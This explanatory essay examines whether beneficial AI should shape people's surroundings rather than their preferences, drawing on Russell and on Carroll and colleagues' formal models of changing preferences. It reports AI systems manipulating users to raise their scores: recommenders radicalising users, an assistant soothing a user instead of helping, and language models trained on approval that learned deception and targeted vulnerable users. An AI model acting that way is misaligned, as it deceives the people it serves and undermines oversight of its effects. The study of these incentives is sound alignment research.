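# Environment-shaping versus person-shaping as a design principle for beneficial AI

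## What the principle says and why people are drawn to it

An AI system can help someone by changing their surroundings, such as the options open to them, the objects in the room, the default settings on their devices, their schedule or their tools. This is environment-shaping. It can also help or steer someone by changing their beliefs, wants, habits, skills or dispositions, which is person-shaping. The design principle is that a beneficial AI should shape environments and not people.

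No founding text states this principle as a rule. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism comes closest to giving it a slogan, calling on people to shape technologies to fit human values and needs "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes that line approvingly in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and offers social media feeds as the clearest example of why it matters. Most of the relevant literature likewise discusses at length what goes wrong when machines change people, and says less about whether changing people's surroundings is any safer.

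### One wish and six ways to help

Suppose a woman, Ruth, wants to go to sleep earlier, and tells her AI agent so. (An agent here is software that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions.) The agent could:

- (a) move her late meetings and dim the lights in the evening;
- (b) set her phone to lock at eleven by default;
- (c) reorder her social media feed;
- (d) tell her what the evidence on sleep says;
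- (e) train a habit, with a small reward for each early night;
- (f) persuade her that she needs less sleep than she thought.

Options (a) and (f) are easy to classify. Option (a) is environment-shaping because it changes the calendar and the lamps but not what Ruth wants. Option (f) is person-shaping, since her bedtime stays the same and only her opinion of it changes.

The cases in between are harder. The lock in (b) is a device setting, but it also depends on Ruth's psychology, because it works through people's tendency to leave defaults alone. Behavioural economists call this a nudge, a change in how choices are arranged or presented that steers people while leaving every option open and easy to take. Ruth can unlock the phone with a tap. Suppose she removes the lock after three months and still puts the phone down at eleven. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that when behaviour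 outlasts the nudge, something inside the person has changed, either her preferences or the mental processes that turn preferences into action.

The feed in (c) is the output of a recommender system, software that selects and ranks what a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Reordering the feed changes what is on Ruth's screen, but what she reads at half past ten affects whether she is drowsy or furious at eleven, and what she reads over a year may affect what she cares about. Option (d) changes a belief, but by giving her reasons, as a doctor would. Option (e) aims to change her dispositions directly, though she may well have asked for it.

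Software has set defaults and ranked feeds for years, but rearranging a person's affairs for them, as in (a), became a mass-market service only in the autumn of 2026. Meta's agent, Muse, can send email, book travel and shop. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks, and that a quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). They too can send email and make purchases, and on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing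 dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, among other uses, spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts, which is close to what Ruth's agent does with her meetings.

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, and Osmonbekov points out that delegated shopping gives the company more influence over which sellers people find. An agent can therefore arrange a user's surroundings to serve someone else's interests, even if it never tries to change anyone's mind.

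### Russell's worry

In this literature, a preference is whatever a person wants or ranks higher, whether or not they have reflected on it. Russell deliberately avoids the word "values" because it suggests moral convictions, and he also means to include choices like which pizza to order. Preferences in this broad sense can conflict within one person. At noon, for example, Ruth may want to be asleep by eleven, but when eleven comes she wants to watch another episode. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values, and notes that these layers can conflict at the same moment.

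Engineers building a system that serves preferences usually write or learn a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes for an AI in training and often stands in for what a person wants. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour brings a high total score.

But a score for satisfied preferences can rise in two ways. The system can change the world to match what the person wants, or change what the person wants to match the world. Russell's example is the feed, whose algorithm is designed to maximize the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. The algorithm can raise that probability by learning what the user likes and showing more of it. It can also do so by making the user's tastes more predictable, since predictable users click more. Russell suggests that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict. The algorithm needs no concept of a mind to change users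 in this way, because the user is one more part of its environment, and some changes to that part raise the score.

In the book, Russell blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, but in the later chapter he writes only that the effect may be adding to polarisation. His argument is about what the target rewards, so it would hold without either claim, even if no feed had yet radicalised anyone.

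Much later in the book, Russell asks why an intelligent machine would deliberately set out to modify human preferences, and answers that it would do so "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". Suppose Ruth wants eight hours of sleep and gets six, and her agent's score depends on the gap between the two. Options (a) to (e) try to help her sleep longer, while option (f) tries to get her to want less sleep. Option (f) takes one conversation and no cooperation from her colleagues, and if it works, the score is perfect. An agent whose score counted only the hours she slept would gain nothing from (f), so the danger depends on what the designers chose to measure.

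Russell's own proposal does not remove the problem. He wants machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, and that start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Ashton and Franklin (2022) object in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that behaviour also forms preferences. A system that influences what people do is therefore learning from evidence it has helped to produce. Russell in effect concedes this, since his chapter lists as an open problem how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

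### Four arguments for the principle

A person who has been successfully changed may well approve of the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which mainly develops a formal model of changing preferences, gives an example. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and truly content. When she made the request, she would have been horrified by this outcome. Her later contentment cannot settle whether the assistant did right, because the assistant produced it.

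Ashton and Franklin describe the same difficulty from the developer's side: once a system influences its users, nobody can tell whether it is serving them well or has changed them so that it seems to. They also cite an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), who secretly altered participants' records of the preferences they had just stated. Participants often shifted their views to match the false record, which suggests that approval can be easy to manufacture.

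This argument removes one defence of person-shaping, that the person is happy with the result, but it does not show that the change was bad. A man who has stopped drinking may also approve only afterwards. Nor does the earlier self automatically have the better claim. Russell notes that people's preferences about end-of-life medical treatment often change dramatically once they are seriously ill, and it is far from obvious that the wishes they had when healthy should govern their care when sick. The argument also applies to some environment-shaping. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially where their initial preferences were weak. Ruth may approve of the eleven o'clock lock partly because she has lived with it.

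Another argument rests on a difference between beliefs and wants that philosophers call direction of fit. We correct our beliefs to match the world, but we act on the world to make it match our wants. If Ruth believes it is ten o'clock when it is midnight, her belief should change. If she wants to be asleep by eleven but is still awake at midnight, nothing is wrong with the want, and her evening should change to fit it. An assistant that instead changes what she wants to match when she actually falls asleep is treating her want like a mistaken belief.

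Russell makes a related point by asking why anyone would agree to such a trade. If Harriet (his standard example of a human user) prefers A to B, and knows that some experience would make her prefer B, then the experience would lead her to choose something she does not now want. He sees no obvious rational reason for her to undergo it. He contrasts this with preference *update*, in which a person learns more about what she wanted all along. If Ruth tries a week of early nights and discovers that she hates them, she has learned something about her preferences, and the agent that arranged the week has not overridden them.

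This argument rules out less than it first appears to, because Ruth's want is about herself. She wants to be someone who goes to bed earlier, and making the world fit that want includes changing her habits. In a similar case from Russell, Harriet says she would like to want cake less. He replies that she already prefers a future with less cake, and that she really wants a mind better able to act on that preference. So direction of fit counts against (f) but gives no reason to object to (e). It supports a rule against changing the want you were asked to serve, which is narrower than the principle.

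Changes to a person's environment are also easier to check and undo than changes to the person. Ruth can open her calendar, see which meetings have moved, and move them back. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the agent may do on its own, can review its work, and can pause it at any time. Nobody has a comparable record of someone's beliefs or tastes. Asking the person is an imperfect substitute, because the wording, order and framing of questions can shift the answers. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in it.

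Satisfaction scores are even worse at detecting influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI advice in which the arguments were tailored to some participants' circumstances while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. Tailoring raised reconsideration from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of greater movement towards the AI's recommendation. Yet participants' ratings of the AI on seven measures, including likeability, trust and perceived correctness, did not detectably change. Participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but a company that looked only at its ratings would have missed the effect.

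This tendency has many exceptions, though. Nobody can unsend an email, and Muse's average purchase is over $200. Ruth's feed is part of her surroundings, but she can't see how another ranking would have looked. Some beliefs change after a single correction. A designer who cares about reversibility would do better to ask whether Ruth can see and undo each action, and to treat "is it outside her?" as a rough first guess.

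The last of the four arguments concerns authority. An AI that sets out to improve people needs a specification of what they should become, and someone at a company has to write it. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reprints a passage in which Russell calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid, since getting them right is very hard and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. Russell would have the machine predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), a technical paper on training agents, similarly describes listing which user preferences are desirable as an "unenviable task". It favours a system with no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences over one with an incentive to instil good ones.

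Some of the public shares this unease. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and the paper discusses this trait under the heading of what people most disliked. Respondents wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". They also feared bias but disagreed about its direction, with some complaining of Western or white male viewpoints and others of "woke" ones. The 18% are a minority, and they rejected something narrower than person-shaping in general. But the disagreement about bias supports the argument, because it suggests that no single set of values a company might choose would be acceptable to everyone.

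The same objection also applies to changing someone's surroundings. Russell makes it against nudges, because each one presupposes a particular idea of a better life, as the choice of eleven o'clock does. If Ruth had never mentioned sleep, an agent that quietly cleared her evenings would be as presumptuous as one that lectured her. Whether the agent has authority depends on who chose the goal, and an agent can pursue a goal Ruth didn't choose by changing only her calendar.

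### Three readings that give different verdicts

People who accept the principle on different grounds can end up with different rules. At least three are in play.

On the *effects reading*, the AI should leave the person as they would have been on the inaction baseline, the course that they and the world would have taken had the AI done nothing. This allows Ruth to change in the ways she would have changed anyway. Suppose that, without the AI, she would have grown used to short nights and stopped wanting to sleep earlier. Then even dimming the lights makes her a different person from the one she would have become. Applied strictly, this reading rules out almost all successful help, and Russell rejects the idea for this reason. He says it is completely impossible for machines to treat human preferences as sacrosanct, because every experience modifies preferences and a useful machine modifies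 experiences. Kanwal and Tran take the same premise further. They argue that if people build their preferences through interaction, an AI cannot avoid influencing that process, so designers should govern its influence.

On the *aims reading*, the AI may affect the person but must not change them as a means to its objective. *Path-Specific Objectives* takes roughly this line. It proposes an agent that does not intend to affect the sensitive parts of the world, and distinguishes this from trying not to influence those parts and from trying to hold them constant. If Ruth sleeps better after (a) and becomes a cheerful morning person, that change is a by-product, and the agent has done nothing wrong. Option (f) fails because the plan consists entirely of changing her opinion. Option (d) is awkward because evidence about sleep helps only if Ruth comes to believe it. Her changed belief is therefore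 a means to the agent's objective, and a strict version of the aims reading rules out honest information. To avoid this, someone who holds the reading has to exempt beliefs that change in response to good reasons, or make Ruth's being well informed part of the objective.

On the *means reading*, the AI may act only on things outside the person. This version is the easiest to check because it requires no guess about motives or long-run effects, but it does require a decision about speech. Words on a screen are outside Ruth, so the rule permits even (f) unless it treats addressing her as acting on her. If it does treat it that way, it forbids honest evidence along with false reassurance. The reading is also easy to exploit. It permits a feed that has learned to keep Ruth up by making her angry, because the feed is a list on a screen and therefore outside her.

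| What the agent does | Effects reading | Aims reading | Means reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Moves meetings, dims lights | Fails if better sleep changes her habits or wants | Passes | Passes |
| (b) Locks the phone at eleven | Fails if the habit outlasts the lock | Passes if the purpose is to end the evening's scrolling; fails if it is to wean her off the phone | Passes |
| (c) Reorders the feed | Depends on what months of it do to her | Depends on what the ranking's score rewards | Passes |
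| (d) Reports the evidence | Fails if she learns something new | Fails unless good reasons are exempt | Fails |
| (e) Trains a habit | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless only the rewards themselves count |
| (f) Argues for less sleep | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The readings agree on (f) but differ on (b) and (c), the defaults and feeds that make up much of what consumer software does to people. They also more or less agree in ruling out (e), which is odd if Ruth asked for it.

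All three leave out permission. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, so for them the fact that a person has changed doesn't show whether the change was acceptable. A related idea is the meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), people generally welcome changes they initiate themselves through knowledge or experience, while manipulation is deliberate change by an outside party without their permission. On that view, (e) is acceptable when Ruth requests it but objectionable when her employer does.

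Adding "unless she asks" to any of the three readings would fix the verdict on (e), but everything would then depend on the quality of the request. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive circumstances without becoming better informed. If a year of late-night scrolling leads Ruth to ask her agent for a livelier feed, her permission is real, but the feed has influenced it.

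## Why an AI that serves preferences may end up changing them

Russell worried that a system can raise its score by changing the person it serves. Carroll and colleagues built a model that shows when doing so raises the score. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that learns from rewards. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent's task is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H. An MDP has only one reward function, so the standard for judging the agent never changes.

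### A model in which wants can change

The Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers whatever inside the person affects how they would rate the agent's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩ consists of the possible states of the world, the possible cognitive states, the actions, a transition rule and a family of reward functions. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′, so one action can change both. When Ruth's agent dims the lights, s changes at once, and θ may change some weeks later if she comes to like mornings.

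The family R_θ has one reward function for each cognitive state. Ruth at noon might give an early night 10 points, while Ruth at 11 p.m. gives it −5. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In that case, the designer has to choose which of those reward functions should count.

The choice remains even if designers treat θ as one more feature of the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. When an action changes Ruth's θ, someone still has to decide whether to score the action by the old θ or the new one. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that designers can recover a "true" reward function behind the changing ones, because that would take either a correct model of every human bias or feedback from a person under ideal conditions that nobody can create.

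The model also assumes the distinction between person and surroundings that the principle depends on, because whoever builds the model must decide what belongs to θ and what belongs to s. For example, a man who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to say that his reward function has changed, but they note that current methods for learning rewards from people often cannot distinguish a full stomach or a false belief from a new preference.

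### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their main example has one unchanging state of the world and two cognitive states. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy material, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His ratings depend on which Bob is judging:

| Who is judging | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracies |
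| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing conspiracies throughout earns −100 on the first step, which natural Bob judges, and 100 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100(H − 2). Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing conspiracies earns more over three (100 versus 30), and its lead grows by 90 with every further step.

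The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for finite, deterministic models with two reward functions, where the change in the person is permanent. If the changed person's long-run average score can exceed the best average available without the change, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. This is because the loss from bringing about the change occurs only once, while the benefit keeps accumulating.

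A defender of real-time reward might object that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, the example's penalty of −100 is too small and should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could raise his penalty again, and so on without end. Real-time reward works only if a point means the same to both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues see no obvious way to guarantee that.

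In another example, the agent's influence is harder to defend. A person's original self gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, while the changed self gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Both selves would rather the agent did nothing. Yet under real-time reward the agent influences the person at every step except the last, because the changed self gives more points for everything. Someone who thinks more points mean a better life could still approve, but they would have to accept changing a person against the wishes of both selves.

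### Scoring by what the person wanted first

The obvious fix is to score every step with Bob's initial reward function, so that changing him later cannot directly improve the score. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is then to do nothing.

But Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences. The policy that best satisfies those preferences would then show him conspiracies forever and draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them.

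Asking again from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will sincerely ask for more of the same. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends this difficulty to assistants, whose previous replies may partly shape a user's next prompt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that society changes too. An assistant closely fitted to a user's past preferences will gradually become a worse fit for both the user and their surroundings, and flattery may make this harder to notice.

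Initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it was meant to protect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he is a poet, he will hate it. An assistant scored by his original ambition gets him writing and keeps encouraging him, even though he now rates his life at −10 on every step. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences; the change is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. Carroll and colleagues point out that the later misery in such examples can be arbitrarily large.

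Derek's case is also a problem for the principle. Suppose the assistant never argues with him and only clears his diary, finds him a desk by a window and books him into readings. It is then shaping his environment to serve a want he already has, and this may leave him just as miserable.

### How far ahead the agent plans

Influencing Bob benefits the agent only from the third step, so making agents short-sighted can help prevent it. An agent that plans one step ahead cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten steps, and a shorter horizon gives an agent less time to make up for what it loses by carrying out a manipulation it can manage.

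However, a short horizon also leaves out later harm. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a higher reward than ordinary news on the first step, but the user becomes disillusioned and rates everything lower from then on. A recommender that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it. One with a longer horizon accounts for the later losses and serves news until the last step, when it serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may be long enough to reward the recommender for getting users addicted.

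Even for a single kind of influence, the incentive can appear and then disappear as the planning horizon gets longer. In one of their constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influencing the person scores worse than doing nothing over horizons of up to five steps, better from six to fifteen, and worse again from sixteen. A designer who tested only horizons of five and twenty steps would miss the incentive.

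It also may not be obvious how far ahead a system plans, because that depends on the longest horizon built into its metric. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but do so by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. Each time its operators retrain the predictor on sessions the recommender has shaped, they carry out a step of ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that a learner planning for the whole session would have found.

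The user's foresight matters too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows this with a model of people trying to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. Users decide reflectively whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. Suppose thrillers hold Ruth for thirty minutes and calm music holds her for ten, though the music does her more good. If she always opens both, the algorithm will offer thrillers. To get it to offer music instead, she must open thrillers less than a third of the time, giving up some enjoyment with each refusal. This is worth doing only if she looks far enough ahead, and users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal. Users need much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest. Shirali holds the user's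 interests fixed within a session, so this problem can arise even if Ruth's interests don't change.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that training for language models currently counts only immediate preferences, and proposes using long-run measures, such as signs that users are losing skills, as constraints or feedback. In this model, the effect depends on which measure developers use. A penalty for lost skills could reveal harm that isn't visible over a short horizon, but adding up users' satisfaction over many months would recreate Bob's problem.

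### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ on which version of the person should judge. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Influences Bob? | Influences Derek? | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person at that step | Yes, from three steps on | No | Rewards making people easier to please |
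| Final reward | Every step's score by the person at the end | Yes, even over one step | Yes | No earlier objection counts |
| Initial reward | Every step's score by the person at the start | No, but keeps him influenced if he starts that way | Yes | Lock-in, or later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score by the person they would have been without the agent | No | Yes | Can still push people off their natural course, and never aims to improve on it |
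| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's course unchanged | No | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score by the current person | No, but keeps him influenced if he starts that way | Yes | Misses delayed harm and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | Every step's score by one chosen reward function | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone must decide which reward function is correct |
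| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy beats | No | No | A single objecting self can block a plan |

Real-time reward, which uses the person's current preferences, fails Bob but not Derek, while initial reward, which uses the person's original preferences, fails Derek but not Bob. A designer who tested either objective on only one of these cases could therefore miss its flaw.

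Some of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots typically learn from human feedback. People compare finished answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward if each word fragment counts as a step, because the judge has read the whole answer by then and may have been flattered by it. If each turn of the conversation counts as a step, it looks more like myopic reward. These matches rest on strong simplifying assumptions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) acknowledges the underlying problem: human preferences constantly drift, and a preference model reduces many dimensions to a single number.

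In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models directly on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to get it through manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can lead ordinary language models to manipulate users, and that a developer who looked only at average behaviour could miss it. Because the users were simulated, it does not show how often real people would be manipulated.

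### The effects reading as a formula

Constrained real-time reward is the effects reading in mathematical form. To define it, Carroll and colleagues need a policy of doing nothing, π_noop, which supplies the inaction baseline. Under that policy the person's cognitive state follows some path over time, or rather a range of possible paths, each with its probability. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities. The constrained objective tells the agent to

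maximise the expected sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), subject to P(path of θ | π) = P(path of θ | π_noop).

The sum is ordinary real-time reward. The condition after it restricts the agent to policies under which the person develops exactly as they would have anyway.

This definition of influence is broad, since it includes side effects. Many other researchers worry only about control incentives, which an agent has when influencing something would help it score higher. An agent rewarded only for acting at random has no control incentive over Ruth's opinions, but it would break the constraint if its behaviour happened to change them. Training methods such as path-specific objectives address the narrower worry about control incentives.

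In all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues tabulate the best policies, the constrained agent takes the default action. This is largely because the constraint requires a preference change to be exactly as likely as it would be under the default action. Suppose Ruth has a 2% chance of becoming a morning person this year if her agent does nothing, and a 10% chance if it dims the lights. The probabilities differ, so the constraint forbids dimming the lights, even if she would be pleased with either outcome.

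The examples exaggerate the problem somewhat. Bob's world has a single state, so there is nothing in his surroundings for the agent to improve. None of the examples gives the agent a useful action that leaves the person unchanged, such as fixing a double booking before anyone notices it. They show that the effects reading rules out deliberate influence, including welcome influence, but they don't show how much ordinary help it would still allow. That depends on how often help leaves the person unchanged, and the last section gave reasons to think this is rare.

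The formula has another flaw. Because it constrains only the net result, it would accept an agent that dimmed the lights and then talked Ruth out of her new fondness for mornings, provided the two effects cancelled within a step. The rule is meant to protect her from influence, but in this case it would give the agent a reason to influence her.

The baseline is also hard to define. Researchers have compared social media feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. For an agent that already runs Ruth's calendar, "doing nothing" could mean keeping its current arrangements, or abandoning them and letting her miss her appointments. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and conclude that designers should be especially wary of influence where the baseline is especially hard to define.

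### Asking every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose allowing an AI to influence a person's preferences if its policy is *unambiguously desirable*. A policy meets this condition if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing, under every reward function the person could come to have. Their ParetoUD objective picks one of these policies that none of the others improves on under one reward function without doing worse under another. The choice does not require comparing amounts of reward across reward functions.

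Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher. The present Taylor, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher disagree about which career is better, but all three think staying stuck is worst. So the agent may talk Taylor into either career, although doing so is plainly person-shaping.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who originated the nudge, proposed a related test, judging nudges by whether the people nudged are better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) takes up the objection that a nudge may itself produce the approval, much as Alice's assistant did. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, his stronger test is whether people approve both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends that test to longer sequences of actions and to selves that may never exist.

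The drawback is that any one of these selves can veto a plan. Natural Bob rightly vetoes the conspiracies, but influenced Bob's scores also count, merely because the agent *could* create him. An agent that is better at persuasion can create more possible selves, so any plan needs approval from more of them. In many settings the only policy left is to do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers might then ask whether to build the system at all.

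ParetoUD can also be too permissive, as another example from Carroll and colleagues suggests. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. His AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This is perfect by his original standard, but he now rates his life −5, whereas he rated it −1 before he became anxious. The policy still passes because every possible Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Whichever Charlie is judging, his anxiety affects his ratings of both outcomes equally, so it cancels out. Similarly, if Ruth always went to bed an hour later than she planned, an agent could frighten her about lost sleep until she aimed for ten o'clock, and every version of her would prefer the resulting bedtime of eleven. In their table of verdicts, Carroll and colleagues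 mark Charlie's case as hard to assess.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would energise her. Tired Diana gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for a nudge, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's case.

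Many people would stop the conspiracy feed and allow the trainer. But an objective that depends only on the states, transitions and scores must treat the two cases alike. Maximizing real-time reward favors influence in both once the horizon is long enough, and the effects reading rules it out in both. Carroll and colleagues consider an agent that could face either situation, and conclude that if the right answers differ, any such objective will get one of them wrong. They grant that Diana's case is open to dispute, since she may have a right to be left on the couch.

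The obvious reply is that the model leaves out too much, including Diana's health, which exercise improves whatever she comes to think of it. Adding her health would also help the aims reading, which otherwise rules out the trainer along with the feed, because in the bare model a nudge increases reward only by changing Diana. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. The argument shows that a rule stated in terms of θ alone cannot separate welcome from unwelcome change, but it doesn't prove that no formal rule can. It also shows that deciding what else to put in the model involves much of the moral judgment.

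One candidate is the person's own view of the change. In the original model, people rate the agent's actions but cannot directly rate a move from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest an extension that would let people express such meta-preferences. Diana might then welcome becoming energised, while Bob might reject becoming a conspiracy theorist.

Another is how the change came about, which, as Kanwal and Tran point out, we cannot tell from satisfied preferences alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, uses coding rules that try to distinguish genuine learning from distortion. A change of position counts as genuine learning if the user reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. It counts as distortion only if it can be traced to the AI's influence within that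 conversation.

A transcript contains some evidence of these things. But Bob might also feel that his new views are authentically his own if he had been influenced, so the test relies heavily on whether he reflected. That is hard to judge from a conversation and even harder to turn into a reward.

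## Training an AI so that it gains nothing by changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose a way to train an agent without first deciding which changes in a person are genuine or good. The agent may still affect the person, but its training gives it no credit for anything it achieves through that effect. This method makes the aims reading of the principle precise enough to program.

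### Delicate state

They split the state of the world into two parts. The robust part, S, contains whatever the agent may freely use to raise its score. The delicate part, Z, contains things it should not use as a means. For Ruth's agent, the calendar and the lamps would belong to S, and her opinions about sleep to Z.

A part of the world counts as delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. *Subtle* means that it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no defensible ranking of the possibilities, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. Sometimes the law forbids rewarding an agent for its influence, as it may with the market price of an asset. A reward may also be unenforceable because the agent could alter the mechanism meant to punish it. *Manipulable* means that deliberately acting on it can easily do harm.

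Removing the agent's reason to influence Z is enough for safety only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a system that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while being pulled in many directions. They regard proving that any system is stable as an open problem.

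### When an agent has something to gain

Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to find out whether an agent has a reason to influence something. The diagram's nodes are the agent's decision, its score and the relevant facts about the world, and the arrows show what affects what. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. That decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has a reason to influence attendance, called a control incentive. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive over it because the lecturer can't influence who falls ill.

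A control incentive over a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score. Whether the incentive is present depends on the numbers attached to the diagram.

In the diagram for a delicate state, the agent's action affects both S and Z at the next step, S and Z affect each other, and both can affect the reward. The action can therefore affect the reward through Z, even if designers leave Z out of the reward function. Suppose they score Ruth's agent only on how long her phone stays locked. Her opinions aren't part of the score, but they determine whether she unlocks the phone, so the agent can still gain by changing them.

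### Holding the person to a default course

The path-specific objective breaks the chain inside the calculation that scores the agent. For each action a that the agent might take, it computes

score(a) = expected total reward if the agent does a, but Z develops as it would under a default action ā.

The calendar and the lamps respond to the action under consideration, while Ruth's opinions develop as they would have anyway. There is no longer a chain from the action through Z to the score, so the control incentive disappears. In the real world all the arrows remain, and Ruth's opinions may well change.

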